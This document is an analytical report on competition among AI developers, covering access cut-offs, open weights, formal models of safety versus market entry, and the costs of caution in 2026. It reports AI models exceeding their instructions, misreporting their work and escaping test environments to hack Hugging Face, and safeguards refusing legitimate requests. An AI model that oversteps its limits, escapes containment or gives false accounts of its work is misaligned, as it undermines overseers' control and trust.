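Computing power has mattered as much as they expected. Cursor had a popular product, billions of dollars from investors and a strong coding model, but it still sold itself to SpaceX. Cursor said SpaceX's chips would let it offer customers more capable models at lower cost.

OpenAI has also built something like a smartphone app store. In December 2025 it began letting outside developers submit apps for review and publication in ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* reported. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to remove any app "at any time for any reason" and forbid developers from building competing models with the requests their apps receive. Under these terms, the dentists' software firm could lose its place in ChatGPT overnight, but it could still sell its assistant through its own website, using another developer's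 model. OpenAI therefore has less control over the firm than Apple has over a company that makes only iPhone apps.

The forecast was less accurate about the models themselves. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are newcomers that train their own models, and Moonshot's best has come close to the frontier. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind and doubted it would continue, and Muse Spark proved them right. They did not foresee that much smaller Chinese companies would take Meta's place.

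This exception may fit Teece's theory better than it seems to. If the House committees are right about state support and copying from American models, these newcomers entered the model business because others supplied or paid for the assets they lacked. Azoulay and colleagues recommended milder support of this kind for the United States, with public agencies negotiating access to computing power and sharing it among universities and startups. Few newcomers without such help have come close to the frontier.

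### Cutting off access

An incumbent can also use its assets directly against entrants. In spring 2025, news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the coding startup Windsurf, reportedly for $3 billion. Windsurf's product competed with Claude Code but ran largely on Claude. In early June, Anthropic cut off almost all of Windsurf's access to its Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay.

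The cut-off hurt Windsurf but didn't put it out of business. The company offered its users Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount, and people with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect them to Windsurf. It also quickly found other suppliers for the Claude 3.x models, though not for the newer Claude 4, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest. Anthropic was withholding its models from a company that its largest competitor was about to own, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an ordinary entrant.

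OpenAI has since made a general rule that, from 20 November 2026, any service giving other people direct access to its models needs its approval, including the routers described earlier. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected misuse, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval. The dentists' assistant would therefore be exempt, but an independent router would need permission from OpenAI, a competitor, to offer one of the router's most important models.

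OpenAI presents the rule as a safety measure, and there is a good argument for it, because when many people share one account, OpenAI can't easily tell which of them is misusing the model. But the rule also has commercial advantages. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese column, argues that OpenAI wants to recover business from resellers that undercut its prices, some by using pools of cheap accounts. According to the column, the rule also bars these services from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to prepare training data for competing models. Outsiders would have trouble separating the two motives, because the same restriction serves both.

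Anthropic restricts access by location and ownership. A policy update that took effect on 12 November bars companies headquartered in unsupported regions or controlled by people or organisations there, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic called the update a clarification. Russian media reported it as a new ban on employees of Russian companies, but the restriction dated from 2025, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

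Customers can end the relationship too. Hale (2026) reports in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that both companies want to rely less on other companies' AI. When developers cut off customers more often, other customers have more reason to reduce their reliance as well.

### Buying the entrant

Buying an entrant is another response, but an expensive one. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reported the deal in June 2026, just over a year after OpenAI's $3 billion approach to Windsurf. The price was about thirty times Cursor's annualised revenue in February. SpaceX was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI rather than defend a lead. A leader could probably afford one or two purchases like this, but it couldn't buy every company that combines an open model with a good scaffold, and each high price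 encourages people to start more of them.

### When an incumbent opens its models

An incumbent can also release open models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this is profitable. In its mathematical model, an incumbent developer sells a deployer access to its AI, which the deployer adapts for its own customers. In a second period, an entrant offers a rival AI at a low fee, and the deployer chooses whichever gives it more profit.

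The incumbent sets a fee and a level of openness, which covers anything that makes adaptation easier, such as downloadable weights, documentation, tools and a permissive licence. More openness lowers the deployer's costs at once, so it does more business and pays more fees. But some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's AI easier to adapt. In the incumbent's favour, the deployer's staff learn how to get good results from its AI, and that knowledge is useless with the entrant's. The deployer stays if

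k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the incumbent's AI in the first period, k is how much it learned from each unit of use, and η is the incumbent's openness. Use in the first period is

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) ÷ 2c

where θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, w is the fee, and c sets the cost of adaptation.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with θ = 5, c = 1, a choice of fees (2.5 or 0.5) and a maximum openness of 1.5. Putting three values of k into their formulas gives the following results.

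| Learning (k) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer's later choice | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 (full) | Entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Incumbent | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent | 9.0 |

When k = 0.20, full openness gives a Q of 3.125, so k × Q is 0.625, well below 1.5, and the deployer leaves. If the incumbent cuts its openness to 0.33, Q falls to 1.67 and k × Q falls to 0.33, which just matches the lower openness, so the deployer stays. The incumbent's first-period revenue drops from 7.8 to 4.2, but it earns another 3.75 in the second period, which slightly more than makes up for the loss. When learning is weaker, keeping the deployer costs too much, so the incumbent opens everything, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is stronger, a low fee pays off because heavy early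 use ties the deployer to the incumbent.

The model suggests that incumbents should be fully open when switching costs are low, yet frontier developers keep their best models closed. One reason is probably that the incumbent in the model still collects its fee after opening up, as Alibaba does when it hosts its own Qwen models for customers. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models without paying the companies that developed them, and if many customers did that, the Harvest strategy would earn little. The model also assumes that the two AIs are equally capable, and it leaves out safety, which might lead a cautious developer to withhold weights even when openness would be more profitable. With k at 0.10, the best strategy that restricts openness and keeps the customer earns 6.8 instead of 7.8, about 13 per cent less.

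Nobody has measured k. Xu and colleagues suggest giving the same new tasks to teams with different amounts of experience with one AI, then comparing their costs on that AI and on a rival's. They also extend the model so that some of the deployer's experience can carry over to the entrant, which makes customers harder to keep and can eliminate the Dominate strategy. In another version, the incumbent buys the deployer, which removes the fee between them but ties the deployer to one AI. The purchase is profitable when learning is strong but can lose money when it is weak. If programmers' skills carry over easily between models, SpaceX would do better to keep offering other companies' models in Cursor than to push everyone towards Grok.

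### What entrants can keep

The best argument for the entrants is that nobody can recall open weights, and the company that released them can't switch off the models others derive from them. In March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access to its first Llama model, somebody posted the weights online. By the end of that year, startups and academic groups had based 30 per cent of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants, according to Azoulay and colleagues. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report that Xu and colleagues cite.

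Closed models can disappear much faster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration also pushed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to customers the government had approved. Customers who had broken no rule lost access or had to wait for it. A company running downloaded weights had no such interruption, though an American ban on Chinese models could still make using those models illegal.

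Some of the largest incumbents in computing also want open models to succeed. In July 2026 Microsoft hosted a letter in which model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Under Teece's theory, the cloud companies have another reason to support open models. They sell computing power, so they earn money from open models they didn't train, and cheaper models may lead customers to rent more machines.

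Switching between models is easy for many uses, as DoorDash told the House committees. But Xu and colleagues point out that having a model's weights doesn't let a company transfer its know-how to another model, because its tests, instructions and connections to other software may suit only one family of models. Where switching is easy, an entrant can win a frontier developer's customer in an afternoon, but the customer can go back just as quickly when the developer releases a better model or cuts its price.

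## Do formal models predict that caution invites entry?

None of the studies of older industries recorded whether a firm had held a product back for safety reasons, so general predictions about caution come from mathematical models. In these models, a stricter safety standard for the incumbent can make entry much cheaper, competition can make every company less careful without changing who wins, and safety spending can protect a company from entrants. The results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about what safety costs.

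### A stricter standard for the incumbent

Incumbents in AI have the most data and computing power, which seems to make them hard to challenge. But Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, point out that a well-known company also has more to lose than a newcomer when its AI misbehaves. Its many users are more likely to discover faults, the public pays more attention, and some rules apply only to companies that train with a great deal of computing power.

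Their mathematical model has one incumbent and one entrant, and each trains a simple statistical predictor in place of a language model. Every question has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. Each company decides what share of its training questions, α, to label with the performance answers, and labels the rest with the safety answers. It then fits its predictor to the mixture, and chooses α to get the best performance it can without a safety error large enough to damage its reputation. With unlimited data, the errors are

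performance error = (1 − α)² × g

safety error = α² × g

where g measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are. If g is 1 and the company's reputation can survive a safety error of 0.81, it sets α at 0.9 and accepts a performance error of 0.01. More data won't remove that error, because it comes from the safety answers and not from a shortage of examples.

The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of data points with which the entrant can match the incumbent's performance while staying within its own safety limit. An entrant with no safety limit uses only performance answers, and its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−ν), where N is its number of data points. An earlier study of language models put ν at about 0.34. The entrant catches up when its error equals the incumbent's, so the threshold is proportional to

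((1 − α)² × g)^(−1/ν)

The threshold is finite even though the incumbent's data are unlimited. Under the formula, if the incumbent doubles its share of safety answers from 10 to 20 per cent, the entrant needs less data by a factor of about 59, or 2^(2/0.34). This factor depends heavily on ν and would be 16 if ν were 0.5.

Real incumbents have limited data, and Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the entrant's advantage depends on how much the incumbent has. When the incumbent's dataset is small, the incumbent is limited mainly by a lack of examples, and the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent. Above a certain size, the amount the entrant needs grows more slowly than the incumbent's dataset, so multiplying the incumbent's data by 16 raises that amount only about eightfold. Eventually it stops growing.

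The advantage also disappears if the best answers for safety and performance are the same, or if the entrant has to meet the same safety standard. Both companies lose some performance by meeting their standards. As the standards converge, the difference between those losses shrinks, and each time it halves, the entrant needs about eight times as much data, or about fifteen times as much once the difference is small. A regulator could therefore remove much of the entrant's advantage by holding both companies to similar standards, though this would also make entry harder. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that if entrants succeed by being less safe, this may lead to a race to the bottom.

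Their model is a poor fit for companies that recombine existing parts. *Safety versus performance* (2025), the published version, acknowledges that it leaves out firms that build services on someone else's AI. The dentists' software firm doesn't have to collect enough data to match a frontier developer, because it can download a model that already reflects an enormous amount. The firm also inherits the model maker's safety choices, unless it changes them through further training.

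The published version lists other simplifications: all users want the same thing and choose the best performer, companies don't compete on price, and the analysis covers whether an entrant can get into the market but not whether it survives. Nobody has yet checked whether language models trained for two conflicting goals follow the same curves as the simple predictors.

Newcomers may not face the laxer standard, either. In banking they may face the stricter one, because some banks avoid Chinese open-weight models over data security. Researchers could measure part of this by running the same attacks on incumbents' and entrants' safeguards and comparing how often the attacks succeed. They would also need to find out how much customers care about any difference, which is harder.

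The model covers only caution that makes an AI less useful, such as training it to refuse certain requests. It does not cover testing, delay or restricted access.

### A race among teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a contest between several teams to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, p, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so

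score = capability − precautions

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

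Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning is worth p × e more to it than letting another team win. But the team also makes a disaster more likely, by x, in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in every N if there are N teams. The gain and the loss balance when

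p = μ ÷ (e × N)

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to work out the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

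Information raises the risk because it tells teams when they need to cut corners. A team that learns it is weak will take more risks to make up for it. Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the leader has a margin of Δ over the second team and takes precautions p, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The second team could overtake by lowering its own precautions to p − Δ, for an expected value of p − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects p × (1 − e), where e is the value it loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. The two are equal when p = Δ/e, and if the leader is more careful than that, the second team gains by overtaking. With e at 1 and a margin of 0.2, the leader's precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

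Adding teams or information sometimes reduces the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one rival. When enmity and μ are both low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

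The most capable team wins in all three cases, because competition makes the teams less careful without changing their ranking. An entrant in this race may therefore make a cautious leader less careful, but doesn't displace it. The effect on the leader's caution depends on how close the entrant is. When capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the second most capable team, so an open-weight developer would have no effect while another frontier laboratory was closer to the lead.

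The model's weak point is its assumption of a single race with one prize. Real companies sell one AI model after another, and coming second can be very profitable. The model also gives the teams no principles of their own, so they are only as careful as the competition allows. We can count the teams, but nobody has a good way to measure the enmity between them or how much speed a laboratory gains by cutting precautions.

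A newer model leaves more room for voluntary caution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. They find that, as in the older model, splitting the same resources among more firms raises the risk of catastrophe. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

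But a firm that can convincingly commit to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. It is doubtful that a real firm could make such a commitment, since Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause partly for fear that others would carry on. The effect also depends on rivals racing for the same prize, so a company selling appointment software would have no reason to slow down when Anthropic does.

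### Safety spending as protection

Most AI failures are less dramatic than the disasters in these races. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the model, one company provides the AI to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Then each firm negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers.

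A firm's cost per sale is

a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

where a is the cost if accidents have fallen as far as training can take them, b is the size of the remaining accident costs, and β measures how quickly more data reduce them. The safety data include the firm's own and a discounted amount of the provider's, which suit the firm's work less well. If the firm does some of the training itself, its best total is

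(β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the cost of a data point and A is how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise.

Competition makes A larger for each firm than it would be for the industry as a whole, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. If there are five firms, their products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, and β is 1, each firm accumulates about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. However, Tsoy does not find that more competitors always mean more safety. Adding firms reduces everyone's profits, and in the same example each firm accumulates about 17 per cent less safety data with five firms than with two.

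The provider may spend too little. Its safety training helps all its customers, but it bears the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit in fees. With subscription fees, a provider that captures half of the benefit might do only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. (This assumes that the firms also train, and that the provider's data count towards a firm's total by their square root.)

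In an appendix, Tsoy considers what happens if another provider could enter the market. Safety spending is a barrier to entry if the existing provider has enough customers. The entrant would have to recover the whole cost of equally good safety training from the customer it won, whereas the existing provider can spread that cost over all its customers. Suppose the training costs $10 million, the existing provider has ten customers, and it can charge each of them half of what the entrant would have to recover. It then collects $50 million above its running costs and keeps $40 million after paying for the training. With one customer, it would lose $5 million.

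Open-weight models weaken this protection. They give firms a cheaper alternative, which reduces the fees the provider can charge, although the provider's best level of safety spending stays the same as long as it stays in business. Firms that switch to an open-weight model generally end up with less total safety training because they lose the provider's contribution.

These results probably don't extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy excludes. A travel agency pays for its chatbot's bad advice in refunds and lost customers, but most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders whom no company had to compensate. The main results also assume that AI never gives one firm enough of an advantage to drive out another, so they don't show whether caution leads to displacement among firms that use AI. If firms could drive each other out, some might invest just enough to remove a competitor, and those that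 left the market would stop investing. Accident costs are fairly easy to measure from fines, refunds and insurance claims.

Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, while Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that safety answers always reduce performance unless the safety and performance goals coincide. Each assumption suits some kinds of caution. Training the dentists' assistant not to invent appointment times makes it both safer and more useful, so a developer that pays for this kind of training shouldn't lose customers. But a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also blocks some legitimate researchers, who may go elsewhere.

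### How quickly could delay use up a lead?

None of these models includes the delay of a finished product, the form of caution that most obviously threatens a developer's lead. The following calculation is only an illustration and does not come from any of the works above. Suppose a developer delays every generation of its models by the same amount. Then

lead after n generations = L − n × d × (1 − s)

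where L is the starting lead in months, d is the delay per generation, and s is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's releases. The table shows the lead in months if L is 6 and d is 2.5.

| Generations | s = 0 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | Gone | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | Gone | Gone | 2 |
| 5 | Gone | Gone | 1 |
| 6 | Gone | Gone | 0 |

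An independent follower (s = 0), with its own chips, researchers and training data, erases the lead by the third generation. If 60 per cent of the follower's progress depends on the leader, the lead lasts six generations.

A dependent follower slows down with the leader because it needs the leader's model to make its own. Suppose the leader plans a release for 1 March, and the follower trains on the new model's outputs and matches it on 1 September. If the leader delays until mid-May, the follower can't start until then and finishes in mid-November, still six months behind. An independent rival due to finish on 1 September would still finish then, so the leader's head start over it would shrink to three and a half months.

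By this reasoning, delay puts a cautious developer at a greater disadvantage against other large laboratories than against companies that copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, so a delay at one does little to slow the other. The makers of open-weight models probably fall between these two cases, and entrants that build on those models depend on the cautious developer indirectly.

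Anthropic argues that distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If that is right, s is well above zero for these developers. Anthropic has also suggested that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of export controls on chips. It has a commercial interest in such measures, and its estimate doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chips.

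The calculation also depends on how many leaders the follower learns from. If 60 per cent of the follower's progress depends on frontier releases in general, and it learns equally from three developers, only 20 per cent depends on any one of them. With s at 0.2, the cautious developer's lead is gone after three generations. The follower might also replace all the missing outputs with those of the other two developers, in which case s would be close to zero. Delay by one company therefore slows followers much less than delay by all the frontier developers at once.

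The formula also assumes that delays accumulate from one model to the next. They do if the developer waits for each model to pass its tests before training the next. If it trains the next model while testing the current one, each release still comes 2.5 months late, but the lead over an independent rival stays at three and a half months. Customers would see the same shorter lead in both cases after one generation, but very different leads after three.

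Finally, the formula can't describe a dependent follower that has caught up. The follower then has nothing left to copy from the leader and must rely on its own research. If that research supplied only 40 per cent of its progress, the follower would probably fall behind again instead of taking the lead.

### Which of these numbers can anyone measure?

Outsiders estimate L at about four to eight months for open-weight models, but these estimates don't account for stronger models that developers haven't released.

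The delay, d, is harder to measure. Only the developer knows when a model was ready, and it may have waited for several reasons, such as a shortage of chips or poor results on tests unrelated to safety. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the date each model finished training and the reasons for any delay.

Nobody has published a measurement of s. Researchers could estimate part of it by training a model with and without a frontier model's outputs in its training data and comparing the results. This would measure the benefit of distillation but not the benefit of knowing which methods work, which followers can sometimes learn from a product or a paper.

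Interruptions in access also provide evidence about s. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it had the same ability. This suggests that s was below 1 for hacking skills, though Z.ai could have learned from other models in the meantime. A longer interruption affecting several frontier developers would be better evidence. If followers kept improving at their usual pace throughout, s would have to be small.

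## What has caution cost frontier developers so far?

Outsiders usually can't tell how long caution delays a frontier developer, but in 2026 several delays became public. OpenAI slowed one model and cancelled another, and Anthropic limited its best hacking model to selected users. There is little sign that customers left because of these delays. The clearer harm to developers came from safeguards that blocked legitimate work, and from Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose.

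### Who counts as cautious?

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe themselves as careful. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing and help it (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The State of AI reports his view that Anthropic's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it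 slows down when it needs to. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed. He puts the risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade but considers current models low-risk.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many left, the companies would lose the people most likely to argue for a delay, along with some of the skill that keeps them ahead.

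Warnings about AI risk can also be good for business. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk cost Anthropic little for years and helped it stand out from its competitors. The sales or time a company gave up are therefore a better guide to its caution than its reputation is.

### Delays and restrictions in 2026

| What the developer did | How long it lasted | What competitors did meanwhile |
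|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in April | About two months, until a safer version came out in June | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by August |
| OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra on 7 August | 27 days, until the first release on 3 September | Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos |
| OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | Two months at most, until GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Moonshot began to sell Kimi K3.1 Pro |
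| Both companies hold back stronger models | Still going on in late November | Unknown |

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so the 27 days in the table are only a rough guide to the delay.

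Part of the slowdown was repair work after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an earlier internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to a news agency report by Seetharaman. Any company whose software had attacked another firm would probably have had to stop and fix it. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

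When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the pause, a limited set of organisations received it first, and paying subscribers and developers were due to follow within days. Its strongest hacking abilities stayed with a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so the pause had not left OpenAI with an outdated product. But the safeguards still use resources after release, as OpenAI monitors all external work in which the model uses tools and describes the computing power required as significant.

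GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer giving up a finished product. OpenAI expected to release it in October and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, however, it went beyond its instructions and did not always give a true account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

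The cancellation may have cost OpenAI little. A coding agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work would annoy paying customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. Customers also had recent alternatives, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna late in the month.

OpenAI did lose some ground in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot began selling in October, scored two points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. For a few weeks, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights was selling a slightly better general model than OpenAI was. This is the closest that events in 2026 came to the feared pattern, in which a careful developer holds back and an open model overtakes it. But two points is a small margin, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.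 GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index.

The wait did not solve every problem. In announcing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

### Safeguards that annoy customers

Anthropic's restrictions had a more visible effect on customers. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for its research, told Axios that the company had been "deliberately more conservative" with the June version of Mythos. Customers complained about the cost of the new models, data sharing, and refusals of legitimate requests. If Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse, the complaint about data sharing was also a result of caution.

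In early September Anthropic released updated models that trigger its safeguards less often. It said the safeguards would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions, and about 60 per cent less often for some users doing cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI was moving the other way that week, warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it.

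Anthropic presumably made the change because it was losing business or expected to. But a filter that gets better at telling doctors from poisoners will interrupt fewer doctors while stopping just as many poisoners. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and also handled unsafe ones better. Some of what customers dislike about caution may therefore be poor engineering, which a developer can fix without taking more risk.

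When Anthropic refused the government's terms, federal agencies stopped using its products, and a better filter could not have prevented that. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the lost sales. Its total revenue still grew more than threefold between 2025 and the first half of 2026, although the second figure covers only six months.

### Models that stay inside

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days earlier, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

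A withheld model can still help its developer keep the technical lead. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's application to sell shares, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer with that plan gets much of a model's value without selling it.

We shouldn't count every withheld model as an act of caution, because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, before any customer had used them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

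### Growth and the share sale

Anthropic's sales show no sign that caution has crippled the company, though their growth has slowed. Going by its published totals, revenue rose nearly 150 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and 45 per cent in the third.

The refusals that customers complained about may have contributed, along with the unpopular models that Mowshowitz blames. Delay seems a less likely cause, because OpenAI paused much of its development and slowed its best model that same quarter and, by his account, still did better than Anthropic.

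On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold at $83, rose above $111 when trading began and settled around $97, valuing the company at more than $1.3 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a higher value, which roughly corresponds to $111 a share.

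Investors bought despite unusual warnings. Anthropic's SEC filing has 90 pages on risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026), and Nolan quotes its statement that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an amendment of 10 November, Anthropic added that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

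We can't tell from the price whether investors marked Anthropic down for its caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that some might, because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic ended up worth much less than the $2 trillion that Tangermann says people had once expected. But Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that US share indexes were at seven-month lows that day, and many investors were already nervous about data centre spending.

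Commentators also disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Tangermann says that it lost $42 billion in 2025 and is nowhere near profitable. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion to accounting rules. Anthropic had raised money through notes tied to the value of its shares, and when the shares rose in value, it had to record a loss though no money left its account. By his figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still held $131 billion.

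A company with that much cash can survive a few months' delay. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so a long pause would cost it much more than a short one.

None of this shows what Anthropic would have earned if it had been bolder. Growth of 45 per cent a quarter is about 13 per cent a month. If releasing its models a month sooner had moved all of its growth forward by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2.2 billion higher. That is probably too high, since sales depend on more than release dates, though customers who leave during a delay may never come back. A serious accident with a model released too early could also cost more than any delay.

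The best comparison would be with an equally capable developer that took no precautions, but there isn't one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic suffered much from delaying or restricting models in 2026, possibly in part because both did so. A delay is far more dangerous when competitors don't slow down. Anthropic's share price may soon provide better evidence, because researchers can now measure how it moves on the day the company announces that it is holding back a model.

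### Do buyers pay for safety?

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers stay with Anthropic largely for reasons other than benchmark scores. It estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, but businesses have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations. Open-weight models have narrowed the gap in scores without matching this integration or the support that comes with it. PitchBook also puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools in large businesses at 54 per cent.

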